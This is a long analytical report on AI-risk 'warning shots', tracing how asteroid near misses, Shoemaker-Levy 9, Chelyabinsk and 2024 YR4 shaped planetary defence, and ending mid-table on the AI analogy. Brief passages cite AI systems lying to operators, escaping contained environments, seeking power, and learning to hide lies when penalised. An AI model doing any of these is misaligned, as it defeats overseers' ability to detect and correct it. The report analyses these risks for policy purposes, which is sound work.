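# Warning shots: whether smaller incidents prepare societies for catastrophic technology, and what asteroid near misses show

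## What a warning shot is and what it is supposed to do

On 23 March 1989 an asteroid passed within half a million miles of Earth, about twice the distance to the Moon. Henry Holt, an astronomer at the University of Arizona, found it on photographic plates he took on 31 March, eight days after it passed. NASA (1989) announced the discovery in April and quoted his remark that "on the cosmic scale of things, that was a close call".

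A warning shot is an event short of catastrophe that gives decision-makers credible evidence of a greater danger while they can still act on it. The phrase comes from the naval practice of firing across another ship's bow to make it stop. The term is now common among people who study the risks of artificial intelligence, many of whom expect governments to take those risks seriously only after something has gone visibly wrong. AISafety.info's *What is a "warning shot"?*, an online reference entry, traces its use in AI safety to a 2019 article by the researcher Paul Christiano. The hope that such events will prompt action also exists outside AI. Planetary defence, the work of finding, tracking and if necessary deflecting asteroids and comets that could hit the Earth, is a natural precedent because it developed after encounters like the one in 1989.

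In this definition, "short of catastrophe" means that institutions are still able to respond. "Credible evidence" means that a competent observer who knew the facts would have reason to think the greater danger more likely or more serious than before, so an event that is merely frightening does not count. The evidence also has to reach people with the power to act, which excludes a fault that an engineer notices but tells nobody about. Finally, there has to be lead time, the time between the warning shot and the last moment when prevention is possible.

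The naval metaphor is misleading because a captain who fires across a bow intends a warning that the other captain understands, whereas nobody aims an asteroid or a reactor fault. Observers have to infer the warning, and they may infer different things. The essayist Gwern Branwen, quoted by a commenter beneath Holly Elmore's essay *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, made this point after Microsoft's Bing chatbot misbehaved in 2023. He wrote that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation", and that what alarms one person looks to another like a small bug that an engineer can patch. He added that the idea undercuts itself, because an event that does real harm is a disaster rather than a warning.

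The first half of this objection is right, which is why this report uses the term "candidate warning shot" for an event that could serve as a warning shot, whether or not anyone takes it as one. The second half doesn't account for the scale of harm. An event can be a disaster for the people it hits and also a warning about something a thousand times larger.

### Definitions in use

People who use the term disagree about whether a warning shot must cause harm and whether anyone must respond to it. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, requires neither. He is concerned with misaligned AI systems, whose objectives lead them to behave in ways their makers did not intend, and in particular with those that seek power over humans. His warning shots are instances of such power-seeking that people see and correct in comparatively weak systems, such as an AI agent lying to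 its operators or breaking out of a contained environment. Researchers may even provoke the behaviour on purpose, in surroundings they are confident they can control. The definition covers small incidents, but only those in which an AI system seeks power, so a terrorist building a weapon with a chatbot's help would not count.

*Preparing for a warning shot*, a post on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, also requires publicity, describing a warning shot as a "public display of misalignment" that falls short of an existential disaster. A broader usage covers any event that makes extreme future risks vivid to policy-makers and the public, whether it is a harm, a discovery or a demonstration. The narrowest usage is in the EA Forum's own topic entry, *Warning shot*, which reserves the term for a global catastrophe that lowers existential risk (the risk of destroying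 humanity's long-term potential) by making people more concerned about later catastrophes. As AISafety.info points out, an AI system that tried and failed to escape its safeguards would be a warning shot under the broad usage but not the narrow one.

Other definitions depend on how people respond to the event. In *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios?*, Kokotajlo (2020) counts an event as a warning shot only if it changes the minds of more than half of the relevant people who were sceptical of existential risk from AI at the time. One reader of his question could think of only one example that might meet this standard, an asteroid that people had to deflect to stop it hitting the Earth, and doubted that even this would be enough. An even stricter version requires more than half of policy-makers to want AI development stopped. The prediction-market question *Will there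 be a warning shot before October 20, 2026?* instead requires a single event to make at least three major AI developers change direction sharply and put much more effort into alignment.

Defining a warning shot by its effect makes it impossible to test whether warning shots work. If an event counts only when it changes minds or policies, then every warning shot succeeds by definition, and ignored incidents are excluded from the sample. Leaving the response out of the definition keeps those incidents in, so that researchers can measure how often warnings work.

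Effect-based definitions also include events that changed policy on a technology but gave no evidence about its risks. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a catalogue of events that activists have used to argue for restrictions on a technology, includes mad cow disease among the warning signs for genetically modified crops. Cattle caught the disease from feed made of meat and bone meal, and genetic modification had nothing to do with it. Yet opposition to modified crops rose by double digits in many European countries between 1996 and 1999, and national bans led to a de facto moratorium in the European Union. AI Impacts rates the case's relevance as low.

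### Neighbouring terms

In a near miss, chance or a last remaining safeguard prevents serious harm. Many near misses are candidate warning shots, but "near miss" describes how the harm was avoided, while "warning shot" describes what the event reveals. An event can therefore serve as a warning even if people dispute whether it was a near miss, as happened with the asteroid that passed the Earth in 1989. The headline in the Los Angeles Times was *The Earth's 500,000-Mile Near Miss* (1989). In an online discussion of NASA's announcement, one reader objected that a miss by some 80 Earth radii is like a car crossing an intersection while another car is 160 metres away, which no driver would call a near miss. The miss seems closer when measured in time, because the Earth had been at the crossing point six hours earlier, according to *Dealing with the Threat of an Asteroid Striking the Earth* (1990),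 a position paper of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics. But the distance hardly affects the warning, which was that nobody had seen the object coming. The same paper estimates that such undetected passes happen once every two or three years.

Engineers call an event a precursor if it completes part of the sequence leading to an accident. For example, a relief valve that sticks open while a reactor runs at low power is a precursor if the same fault at full power could uncover the core. A warning shot doesn't have to be part of the cause of a larger accident. It only has to be evidence of the danger, as an asteroid near miss is, even though it doesn't make a later impact more likely.

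In political science, a focusing event is a sudden, harmful and widely known event that draws attention to a problem. A flood can make a parliament pay attention to its dykes even if hydrologists learn nothing new from it. A warning shot does not have to be harmful or widely known, but it must reach people who can act.

In writing on AI, the term most often confused with "warning shot" is "fire alarm". AI Impacts uses a definition from a 2017 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, under which a fire alarm creates "common knowledge that action is now due and socially acceptable". Common knowledge requires each person to know the thing, know that the others know it, and know that the others know that everyone does. If ten ministers each read the same alarming report in private, find it convincing, and wait for somebody else to speak first, they have received a warning shot but not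 a fire alarm. There can also be a fire alarm without a warning shot, when a crowd agrees to act on poor evidence.

Writers don't always follow these distinctions. According to the EA Forum entry, some use "warning shot" and "fire alarm" as synonyms for "warning sign", the entry's term for any event that raises concern about an existential risk.

### Three hard cases

An incident is a warning shot only in relation to some greater danger, so anyone who uses the term has to say which danger they mean. The 1986 reactor explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, is a hard case because it was the worst nuclear accident on record. If the danger is that a reactor can explode and burn, Chernobyl was the catastrophe itself. But it also showed that fallout could cross a continent while no convention obliged the responsible government to alert its neighbours, and in that respect it was a warning about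 every other reactor near a border. The reforms that followed show how governments respond to a disaster, but they are weaker evidence of how governments respond to small signs of one still to come.

The ozone hole fits the definition even though it involved no accident, because a discovery can give decision-makers evidence just as an explosion can. In 1985 scientists reported severe thinning of the ozone layer over Antarctica. The thinning was already under way, and chemists had been predicting it in general terms since 1974. AI Impacts follows the same logic when it dates its examples by when the public learned of them. It dates the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left hundreds of black men with syphilis untreated for decades, to 1972.

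ChatGPT is the hardest of the three to classify. OpenAI released the chatbot as a product in November 2022, and about 100 million people were using it within two months. It showed what AI systems could do, which is evidence of danger only to someone who already believes that more capable systems would be more dangerous. Other people saw a tool to buy or a competitor to catch. AI Impacts lists a term for that last reaction, the "Sputnik moment", in which a country recognises that its competitors have an ability it lacks and changes course. The same demonstration can prompt one government to regulate AI and another to speed up its own AI development. ChatGPT is best classed as a candidate warning shot because whether people took it as a warning depended largely on what they already believed.

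### Readiness

A warning shot is supposed to produce readiness, which has four parts: the means to detect a danger, the knowledge and tools to counter it, the authority to use them, and practice in doing so. Public concern and legislation may lead to readiness, but a country can have both and still be unable to act when the danger arrives.

The AIAA paper's recommendations illustrate these parts. For detection, it recommended a systematic search, because existing telescopes were finding only 10 to 20 Earth-crossing asteroids a year while an estimated thousand or more large ones remained unknown. New telescopes would cost $2–3 million each, and the paper described support for the teams running them as perhaps even more important. For tools, it recommended a study of systems to deflect or destroy an asteroid. These proposals also required authority, because nations would have to agree on when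 to use an interception system that might carry nuclear warheads, and someone would have to assign responsibilities for the search. The paper did not propose exercises to practise a response, which is the part planners most easily postpone.

A missing part can make the others nearly useless. Without a way to deflect asteroids, even a perfect search would provide only the date and place of an impact, which is useful for evacuation and little else. A deflection system that no government has the authority to launch would be even less useful.

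### The argument in five steps

Many people expect warning shots to bring about readiness, but they seldom spell this expectation out. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse*, another essay on the EA Forum, describes the everyday version, in which a warning shot comes, politicians wake up, and they pass laws that reduce the risk before it is too late. The essay's author once assumed this and now questions it. The researcher Ben Garfinkel, whom Carlsmith quotes, gave a more careful version in 2020. He argued that if AI progress is gradual and the problem is real, people should notice it well before it becomes catastrophic, and presumably they will not press ahead with systems that keep failing in the same alarming way.

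Set out in full, the argument has five steps:

1. Smaller events come before the catastrophe, and early enough to leave useful lead time.
2. People notice these events and attribute them rightly.
3. Decision-makers read them as signs of the greater danger.
4. Attention becomes policy.
5. The policy fits the greater danger and lasts as long as the danger does.

How early a warning shot can come depends partly on the hazard. Some dangers may have no smaller version, or one that appears only weeks ahead. Carlsmith prefers early warnings because weak systems are easier to control and because early warnings give researchers longer to work on the problem.

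Attribution means establishing what caused an event well enough to convince the people who must act on it. An AI agent (an AI system that pursues a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or a command line) might carry out most of an attack that makes a power grid fail. The government may then blame the hostile state that ordered the attack, the utility may blame old software, and both will be partly right. Even correct attribution doesn't settle how officials interpret the event. They can agree that an AI agent caused the failure and still regard it as a fault in one product, or be reassured by how quickly engineers restored the power.

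Turning attention into policy usually requires a policy window, a short period when a recognised problem, a ready solution and a favourable political mood coincide. It also requires that the policy's losers don't block or ignore it. Carlsmith thinks it plausible that all reasonably cautious actors will know that certain AI systems are dangerous, and that others will deploy them anyway, for profit or advantage or because they think the risk is lower. Competition then pushes the cautious actors to deploy them too.

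His example of a policy that does not fit is technical. If developers train a system by penalising it for lying, they may teach it only to avoid the lies they would detect. The visible incidents then stop, but the underlying objective remains. Worse, the developers get no further warnings, because the system has learned to hide its lies.

### What the chain implies

Each step presupposes the ones before it, so the chance that a given sequence of events leads to readiness is a product of conditional probabilities:

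P(readiness through a warning shot) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × P(4 | 1, 2, 3) × P(5 | 1, 2, 3, 4)

The upright bar means "given that". For example, P(4 | 1, 2, 3) is the chance that attention becomes policy, given that an early event has occurred and that people have attributed and interpreted it correctly. If every factor were 0.7, a value chosen only for illustration, the product would be 0.7 to the fifth power, or about 0.17. So someone can think each step is likely to succeed and still have to conclude that the whole sequence will probably fail. Factors of 0.9 would give about 0.59, and factors of 0.5 about 0.03.

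None of these numbers is an estimate, and the method has a known weakness. Carlsmith uses it too, multiplying the probabilities of six conditional premises to reach about a 5 per cent chance of AI catastrophe by 2070 (he later raised this to more than 10 per cent). He cautions about assigning subjective probabilities to loosely defined claims in an argument with many steps. One problem is that the result can depend on how many steps the author divides the argument into. Ten steps at 0.7 each give about 0.03, but splitting a step in two does not change the real probability. The remedy is to estimate each step's probability on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. A government that has correctly traced an incident to its cause and understood what it portends is probably competent, and so more likely than governments in general to pass a sensible law. The later steps may therefore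 deserve probabilities above 0.7. The steps are also not all-or-nothing in practice, since a policy can partly fit the danger.

The product also covers only one route to readiness. Foresight alone can also lead to readiness, as when states negotiated the Outer Space Treaty before any major disaster in space. A low product therefore does not mean that the world will be unready.

Defenders of warning shots can reply that there will be more than one. If each of three independent warnings has a 0.17 chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.17)³, or about 0.43. With thirteen warnings, it exceeds 0.9. On this view, a society can mishandle several warnings and still respond well to another.

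But the assumption that incidents are independent is almost certainly false here. Successive incidents face the same legislature, the same companies under the same competitive pressure, and the same shortage of people able to investigate. If the first incident led to no action because no agency had the authority to act, the second will lead to none for the same reason unless somebody has created that authority in between. To calculate the effect, we can keep the probability of every step at 0.7 but give some steps a shared outcome, so that they fail either for all events or for none.

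| Steps with a common outcome | One event | Three events | Very many events |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.17 | 0.42 | approaches 1 |
| One | 0.17 | 0.39 | approaches 0.70 |
| Two | 0.17 | 0.35 | approaches 0.49 |
| Three | 0.17 | 0.30 | approaches 0.34 |
| Four | 0.17 | 0.23 | approaches 0.24 |
| All five | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

With three events, the loss is moderate at first. The last column matters more for anyone who expects a society to learn from a long run of incidents. If the political step and the durability of the policy both depend on fixed features of the society, no number of warnings can raise the chance of success above about one half. Raising it further would require a change in those features, which may have causes unrelated to the warnings.

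Dependence between incidents can also help. An incident that doesn't lead to adequate policy may still leave behind an investigating body, a set of records or a few officials who remember it, and these make the next incident more likely to lead to adequate policy. But it can also get people used to such incidents, so that each later one has to be larger to get the same attention.

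## How asteroid near misses led to planetary defence

Planetary defence grew out of a series of warnings over forty-five years. Some were near misses. The others were a scientific hypothesis, a comet that hit another planet, an explosion over a Russian city and an alarm that astronomers cancelled within a month. By the end of that period, NASA had an office for planetary defence and a tested way of moving an asteroid. It had also found about 45 per cent of the near-Earth objects (asteroids and comets whose orbits pass close to the Earth's) that are at least 140 metres across, half the share that Congress had wanted by 2020.

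### From a hypothesis to a survey, 1980–1998

In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his geologist son Walter and two chemists proposed that an object about 10 km across had hit the Earth and killed off the dinosaurs. They had found a thin layer of clay, dating from the extinction, that contained far more iridium than ordinary rock. Iridium is scarce in the Earth's crust and more common in asteroids. *The Worst Case* (Marks, 2022), a philosopher's critique of planetary defence policy, traces the sense that people could and should prevent an impact to this proposal. Marks writes that workshops, a congressional mandate and a survey followed "in impressively short order".

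After scientists proposed in 1980 that an asteroid impact had killed the dinosaurs, Congress took ten years to ask for a study, and NASA took eighteen to start a properly funded survey. The hypothesis gave astronomers a more urgent reason to look for asteroids, but the search had already begun. Eleanor Helin and Eugene Shoemaker started looking for objects that cross the Earth's orbit in 1973, using telescopes on Palomar Mountain in California, and a second Palomar survey followed in 1982. By 1990, according to the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics, the two surveys had found about half of the 96 known Earth-crossers.

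Politicians became involved after the asteroid 1989 FC passed Earth unnoticed in March 1989. Three months later the astronomer David Morrison gave a presentation on cosmic catastrophes to a House subcommittee. In April 1990 a paper from the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA) used an estimate from his presentation that an average person's risk from impacts is comparable to the risk of an aeroplane trip. The paper also estimated that a collision with 1989 FC would have released the energy of 1,000 to 2,500 megatons of TNT, enough to kill millions of people at once in Tokyo or Los Angeles. *US space policy and planetary defense*, an article written about 2014 for The Space Review, credits the AIAA paper with prompting Congress to order a study from NASA in the agency's 1990 authorisation. NASA delivered the study, *The Spaceguard Survey*, in 1992. It proposed an international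 search led by the United States, and a House committee held a hearing on the subject on 24 March 1993.

Four years after the near miss, Congress had a plan but NASA had no new survey. In March 1993, as part of the existing search, Eugene and Carolyn Shoemaker and David Levy, working at Palomar, discovered a comet that Jupiter's gravity had torn into pieces. Astronomers counted 21 fragments, the largest about 2 km across, and calculated that they would hit Jupiter in July 1994. Astronomers around the world therefore had telescopes ready when the fragments struck and threw up clouds of debris thousands of miles wide. Comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 fits the definition of a warning shot well because it showed television viewers that large impacts still happen, although it never threatened the Earth and so was not a near miss.

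Late in 1994 the House passed a bill that would have required NASA to catalogue, within ten years, every comet and asteroid over 1 km across that crosses the Earth's orbit. The bill never reached the President, but NASA still convened a second working group, under Eugene Shoemaker, which reported in 1995. Early in 1997 Shoemaker asked Congress for more money. In 1998 NASA adopted the goal of finding 90 per cent of these large objects within a decade, and an office was set up at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California to coordinate the search.

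This survey is the clearest success in the history of planetary defence. *From Detection to Deflection* (2025), a hearing briefing from the House Subcommittee on Space and Aeronautics, puts the number of near-Earth objects over 1 km at up to 1,000, of which astronomers have detected about 95 per cent. Marks notes that they have found no large one on course to hit the Earth for at least the next century. Finding the asteroids removed much of the apparent danger without anyone having to deflect one, because part of the danger was not knowing where they were.

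### A mandate without money

The George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act of 2005 set the next target. It required NASA to find, within fifteen years, 90 per cent of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across, which are large enough to devastate a region. The Act also made detecting near-Earth objects one of NASA's statutory purposes.

Discussion of a wider survey began before 2004, when astronomers discovered Apophis, the asteroid that is the obvious candidate for the event behind this law. NASA's *U.S. Congressional Hearings and Statements* (2008) lists a House hearing of October 2002 on what should follow the search for 1 km objects, and in 2003 a team that NASA had commissioned recommended going down to 140 metres. The House Subcommittee credits that team with prompting the Act and does not mention Apophis in this connection. For a few days in December 2004, the calculated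 chance that Apophis, which is about 340 metres wide, would hit the Earth in 2029 exceeded 2 per cent, and the alarm may have helped the bill through.

The new task was much harder than the old one. There may be 25,000 objects over 140 metres, compared with 1,000 over 1 km. A 140-metre asteroid also reflects only about one-fiftieth as much sunlight as an equally dark 1 km asteroid at the same distance, because reflected light depends on cross-section, which grows with the square of the diameter. Yet NASA's spending on the search stayed at about $4 million a year, roughly a third of what its headquarters staff spent on travel. In 2010 the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, concluded that this was grossly insufficient to meet the target set in 2005. NASA missed the 2020 deadline by a wide margin.

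### Chelyabinsk, a new office and a deflection test

On 15 February 2013, an asteroid about 18 metres across exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk with the energy of roughly 440,000 tonnes of TNT. The blast broke windows across 200 square miles, injured more than 1,600 people and caused about $33 million in damage. Nobody had detected the asteroid beforehand, partly because it approached from the direction of the Sun, where ground-based telescopes can detect very little.

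The Space Review credits the Chelyabinsk explosion with spurring a NASA initiative and the creation of two international bodies. In June 2013 NASA issued a "Grand Challenge", a public call for ideas on how to find threatening asteroids and protect the Earth from them. In October 2013, eight months after the explosion, the UN General Assembly authorised an International Asteroid Warning Network, through which observatories share what they know about threatening objects. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, which brings space agencies together to plan deflection missions, held its first policy discussions in February 2014. The organisers could build on existing work, since a foundation in Italy and the Minor Planet Center in Massachusetts, the world's clearing house for asteroid observations, had been coordinating the search since the 1990s.

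NASA took longer to reorganise its own work, and the immediate justification was an audit. In September 2014 the agency's Inspector General, its internal auditor, found a single executive managing a loose collection of research activities and recommended a formal programme. According to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025), officials used that recommendation to justify creating the Planetary Defense Coordination Office in January 2016. Chelyabinsk may have made them more receptive to it.

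The office then funded the first test of deflection, the Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART). NASA launched the spacecraft in November 2021 and crashed it into the asteroid Dimorphos in September 2022. Dimorphos circles a larger asteroid, Didymos, so astronomers could measure the effect of the collision by timing Dimorphos's orbit, which became about half an hour shorter. The AIAA had recommended a study of ways to deflect asteroids thirty-two years before the collision. DART showed that one method worked on one asteroid, but NASA has not demonstrated other methods, such as nuclear explosions or spacecraft that pull an asteroid gently off course with their own gravity.

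### The alarm over 2024 YR4

The warning system was first put to real use in January 2025. A telescope in the Asteroid Terrestrial-impact Last Alert System had discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 at the end of December, and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's software identified a possible impact on 22 December 2032. NASA's rules require a formal notification when an object more than 10 metres across has at least a 1 per cent chance of hitting the Earth. 2024 YR4 passed 1 per cent on 27 January. Two days later the International Asteroid Warning Network sent the UN's space office its first formal warning, according to Space Daily's *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold* (2026). The estimate peaked at 3.1 per cent on 18 February. By 24 February, NASA had concluded that the asteroid posed no significant threat.

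Good measurement usually makes an asteroid's estimated chance of impact rise and then fall sharply, though this looks like an error. Suppose astronomers know only that the asteroid will be somewhere on a line 100 Earth diameters long on the day of the encounter, with every position equally likely. If the Earth lies on that line, the chance of impact is about 1 per cent. If better observations shorten the line to 32 diameters and the Earth still lies on it, the chance rises to about 3 per cent. If further observations shorten the line again and leave the Earth outside it, the chance falls almost to zero. The real calculation uses unequal probabilities, but the pattern is the same, and an asteroid that was going to hit would produce the same early rise.

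The Moon remained a possible target. Strickland (2026), in *New data shows asteroid 2024 YR4 will narrowly miss the moon*, reports that the estimated chance of a lunar impact had reached 4.3 per cent by June 2025, when the asteroid was fading from view. Astronomers expected to wait until 2028 to observe it again, but two of them, Andy Rivkin and Julien de Wit, worked out that the James Webb Space Telescope might just detect it in February 2026. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* describes how they measured its position against stars that another spacecraft, Gaia, had mapped precisely. The asteroid will miss the Moon by about 22,900 km. Farnocchia (2026), in *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4*, puts its diameter at about 61 metres and reports that it cannot hit the Earth or the Moon for at least a hundred years.

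Earlier alarms led to most of the system that handled this one. The NASA Office of Inspector General had found no official notification procedure in 2014, and the warning network dates from the year of Chelyabinsk. The alarm did not test the harder part of the system, mounting a deflection mission. If the risk to the Earth had still been unresolved when 2024 YR4 faded from view in spring 2025, governments might have had to commit to such a mission before the 2028 observations. DART took about five years from its first congressional funding to its collision, and a spacecraft has to reach an asteroid well before the impact date to deflect it enough. A mission begun only in 2028 would probably have arrived too late.

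### Where the money came from

*How Planetary Defense Grew More Than 4000% in 15 Years*, an analysis by the Planetary Society, an American group that campaigns for space exploration, concludes that "External events drive policy" and "Internal events drive funding". Funding grew from $3.3 million in 2008 to $137.8 million in 2023. Most of that growth came in a few jumps, and their timing fits the external events poorly.

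| Fiscal year | Budget, requested or enacted | Recent events | What the money was for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998–2010 | About $4 million a year | Jupiter impact (1994), Apophis (2004) | Searching with ground telescopes |
| 2011 | About $20 million | None since Apophis | A wider search, partly for places astronauts could visit |
| 2014 | $40.5 million | Chelyabinsk (2013) | A wider search, partly for an asteroid to capture |
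| 2019 | About $150 million | None since Chelyabinsk | The DART spacecraft |
| 2023 | $137.8 million | Near misses in 2019 and 2020 | Work on a space telescope, NEO Surveyor |
| 2026 | $300 million for NEO Surveyor alone | 2024 YR4 (2025) | Building NEO Surveyor |

The first jump in funding followed a change in plans for human spaceflight. In 2009 a review committee told the Obama administration that Constellation, the programme to return people to the Moon by 2020, was unsustainable, and suggested a near-Earth asteroid as one alternative destination. In its budget request for 2011, NASA cancelled Constellation and raised funding for asteroid observations to about $20 million. The agency explained that some of the objects it found might become destinations and sources of materials for explorers.

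The Space Review places the same increase after the National Research Council's critical report, while the NASA Office of Inspector General describes NASA as scaling up its search in response to the 2005 mandate. The dates cannot show whether the report or NASA's interest in asteroids for its astronauts led to the increase, because the report and the funding request both appeared in 2010. The mandate alone is a weaker explanation, since it had hardly affected spending in five years. But once NASA wanted asteroids for its astronauts, the mandate allowed it to request the money under a duty that Congress had already given it.

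The second jump in funding is the strongest evidence that Chelyabinsk increased spending. NASA published its 2014 request about two months after the explosion, and The Space Review interprets the near-doubling to $40.5 million as a sign of growing awareness. But the same request proposed the Asteroid Redirect Mission, in which a spacecraft would bring a small asteroid into orbit around the Moon for astronauts to study, and NASA wrote that the extra observations would support this mission. Federal agencies usually send their budget plans to the White House the preceding autumn, so the outline of the request probably predated the explosion. Chelyabinsk probably did not cause the increase, though it made the increase easy to defend in Congress.

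NASA never sent astronauts to an asteroid, and it abandoned the redirect mission in 2017, but the funding for the search continued. The NASA Office of Inspector General puts the observations programme's 2025 budget at $41 million, almost exactly the 2014 figure, which was meant to last a single year. Planetary defence thus gained permanent funding for a reason that had little to do with public safety. After inflation, though, that funding has shrunk, and nearly all the growth in planetary defence spending since 2014 has gone into spacecraft.

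In 2017 Congress began giving DART, NASA's first planetary defence mission, money that NASA had not requested. Members from Maryland probably urged it to do so, because the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory in their state had skilled engineers and no other planetary mission to give them. NEO Surveyor, a telescope for finding dangerous asteroids, had no such support. Its designers repeatedly entered it in NASA's competition for medium-sized planetary missions and lost, because the judges were choosing on scientific merit and it was mainly a safety project. It moved forward only when planetary defence had its own line in the budget. Even then, the Inspector General had to recommend in 2020 that NASA ask Congress for the money to finish the survey.

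Good evidence therefore supports the second half of The Planetary Society's conclusion. Each large increase coincided with something an established part of NASA or a member of Congress already wanted.

### Whether events drove the policy

The first half is less certain. The Planetary Society lists six external events between 1989 and 2013 and four actions by Congress, in 1990, 1994, 2005 and 2014. Each action came in the same year as an event or the year after. Of the 26 years from 1989 to 2014, 11 had an event or followed a year that did. If the four actions had been timed at random, the chance of all of them falling in those 11 years would be (11/26)⁴, or about 3 per cent.

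That would be strong support if someone had drawn up the list of events without knowing the policies. The count also leaves out several policies that followed no recent event, including NASA's 1998 survey goal, a 2008 law that ordered a plan for notification and emergency response, the 2010 national space policy, the 2016 office and a 2022 law that told NASA to give NEO Surveyor priority. With these five included, four of nine policies came soon after an event, compared with about three expected by chance. The numbers are too small to prove anything, but they do show how much the pattern depends on which cases are chosen.

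The list of events is selective as well. In July 2019 an asteroid between 60 and 130 metres wide, 2019 OK, passed well inside the Moon's orbit, and astronomers discovered it only that day. In June 2020 another, 2020 LD, also passed closer than the Moon, and they discovered it only afterwards. The NASA Office of Inspector General estimates that if 2020 LD had hit Earth, it would have released the energy of 200 megatons of TNT and levelled buildings more than 20 km away. Both asteroids were smaller than 1989 FC and passed much closer, but neither near miss led to a new mandate. The 2005 mandate covered only objects at least 140 metres wide, so it did not cover 2019 OK and may not have covered 2020 LD, which was between 50 and 200 metres wide. The two passes were a reason to search for smaller objects, but Congress kept the same threshold when it legislated again in 2022.

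Shoemaker-Levy 9 has the strongest claim to having prompted action. The Space Review argues that without it the policy of finding asteroids would probably have advanced "far more slowly, if at all". The timing supports this, since the AIAA paper, the 1992 study and the 1993 hearing had not produced an order to carry out the survey, whereas the House voted for one within months of the impacts. Its science committee had already stated in 1991 that the chances were small but the consequences were large enough to justify preparing. The argument had hardly changed by 1994, but many more politicians were willing to act on it.

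The claim that planetary defence would have developed "more slowly" without Shoemaker-Levy 9 is convincing, but "if at all" goes too far. Congress had requested a detailed plan before the comet was discovered, and the people who wrote it would have gone on lobbying. The comet also changed less than the claim suggests. The 1994 bill failed, the funded survey took another four years, and the Clinton administration's space policy, as The Space Review points out, did not mention asteroids. Shoemaker-Levy 9 is best understood as speeding up the adoption of an existing plan. It could do this partly because an earlier warning, 1989 FC, had led to that plan, so in this case it helped that the warnings were not independent.

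### Planetary defence in late 2026

According to the most recent official estimate, from April 2025, astronomers have found about 45 per cent of near-Earth objects over 140 metres, up from 24 per cent in September 2014. That is a gain of about 2 percentage points a year. At that pace they would reach 90 per cent around 2047, or perhaps later, because the remaining objects are on average harder to find.

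NASA is building NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that will detect asteroids by their heat. Dark asteroids reflect little sunlight but glow in the infrared as the Sun warms them. The telescope can also search closer to the Sun than observatories on the ground. NASA confirmed the project in November 2022, after a shortage of funds had raised the estimated cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion and moved the launch from 2026 to no later than June 2028. Construction is well advanced. NASA's *NEO Surveyor’s Sunshade Gets Inspected* (2026), a photograph released in October, shows the spacecraft's large sunshade on an assembly ring in a clean room at BAE Systems. NASA expects the telescope and the new Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile to increase the rate of discoveries tenfold.

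NEO Surveyor's funding has survived so far, though it is hard to credit the asteroid 2024 YR4 with that. For 2026 the White House requested $266.3 million for the telescope and Congress provided $300 million, according to The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget*. That was 13 per cent more than requested, but planetary science as a whole received 34 per cent more than requested. *The FY 2027 NASA budget request* (Dreier, 2026) reports that the White House proposed to cut NASA's science budget by 46 per cent for 2027. The proposal kept NEO Surveyor, but it also kept the Roman Space Telescope and Dragonfly, a mission to Saturn's moon Titan, neither of which is a planetary defence mission. All three projects are close to launch, which is a simpler explanation for their survival. A congressional committee has since proposed $283.7 million to keep NEO Surveyor on schedule, according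 to the American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2026).

Other parts of the system look weaker. In May 2025 the Planetary Defense Coordination Office had one full-time civil servant, helped by a contractor, and the NASA Office of Inspector General judged that the thin management it had criticised in 2014 largely remained. Staff at two observatories told the auditors that overdue maintenance was hampering their work. The most sensitive planetary radar in the world, at Arecibo in Puerto Rico, collapsed in 2020, and the main American radar still in use, at Goldstone in California, is about fifteen times less sensitive. A few minutes of radar observation can make the estimate of an asteroid's orbit far more precise, which is what officials most need during an alarm like the one in 2025. NASA has at least studied that alarm, and lists among its publications a May 2025 review of the lessons and a fuller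 hazard assessment from January 2026.

The international groups can share data and plan missions, but they cannot order a launch. The Space Review identified two legal gaps. Nobody knows who would be liable if a failed deflection moved the point of impact from one country to another, and the Outer Space Treaty forbids stationing nuclear weapons in space, even though a nuclear explosion may be the only way to stop a large asteroid found late.

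Marks worries most about that last case. A comet as large as the object that killed the dinosaurs would become visible only at about the distance of Jupiter and could reach the Earth in less than a year, far sooner than anyone could build and launch a defence. He wants nuclear interceptors ready in advance, which would carry its own dangers. Current policy concentrates on objects that could destroy a city or a region, because they are much more likely to hit the Earth.

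Planetary defence will next draw a large audience in April 2029, when the asteroid Apophis passes within 20,000 miles of the Earth. It will be visible to the naked eye, with virtually no risk of impact. NASA has a spacecraft that could study Apophis afterwards, but the White House proposed cancelling that mission in its 2026 budget. The NEO Surveyor telescope should be in orbit by the time of the flyby. NASA expects it to take ten to twelve years to complete the survey that Congress ordered in 2005, so if it launches on time it would finish between 2038 and 2040, about half a century after 1989 FC went by unseen.

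## What the asteroid analogy supports and where it fails

Governments began to build planetary defence before a large impact had killed anyone, which is why it looks like a precedent for other dangers. As an argument, the analogy runs as follows:

1. Small impacts and near misses made a rare catastrophe credible to people who had never seen one.
2. Governments then set up institutions to prevent it before it happened.
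3. Incidents with a new technology resemble small impacts in the ways that mattered.
4. So such incidents can lead governments to prepare for a technological catastrophe before it happens.

The history of planetary defence supports the first two statements, although much of its funding came for other reasons. If "can" in the conclusion means only that the effect is possible, one real case is enough. But anyone who relies on warning shots needs to show that the effect is likely, and a single success can't show that. The argument therefore depends mostly on the claimed resemblance, which is tested for advanced AI in the table below.

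| Feature | Asteroids | Advanced AI | What the difference affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| One process behind small and large events | Yes | Doubtful: fraud, faulty agents and power-seeking systems have different causes | Whether an incident is evidence of the greater danger |
| A probability that experts can compute | Yes, once they have measured an orbit | No, only judgement | Whether officials agree on what an incident means |
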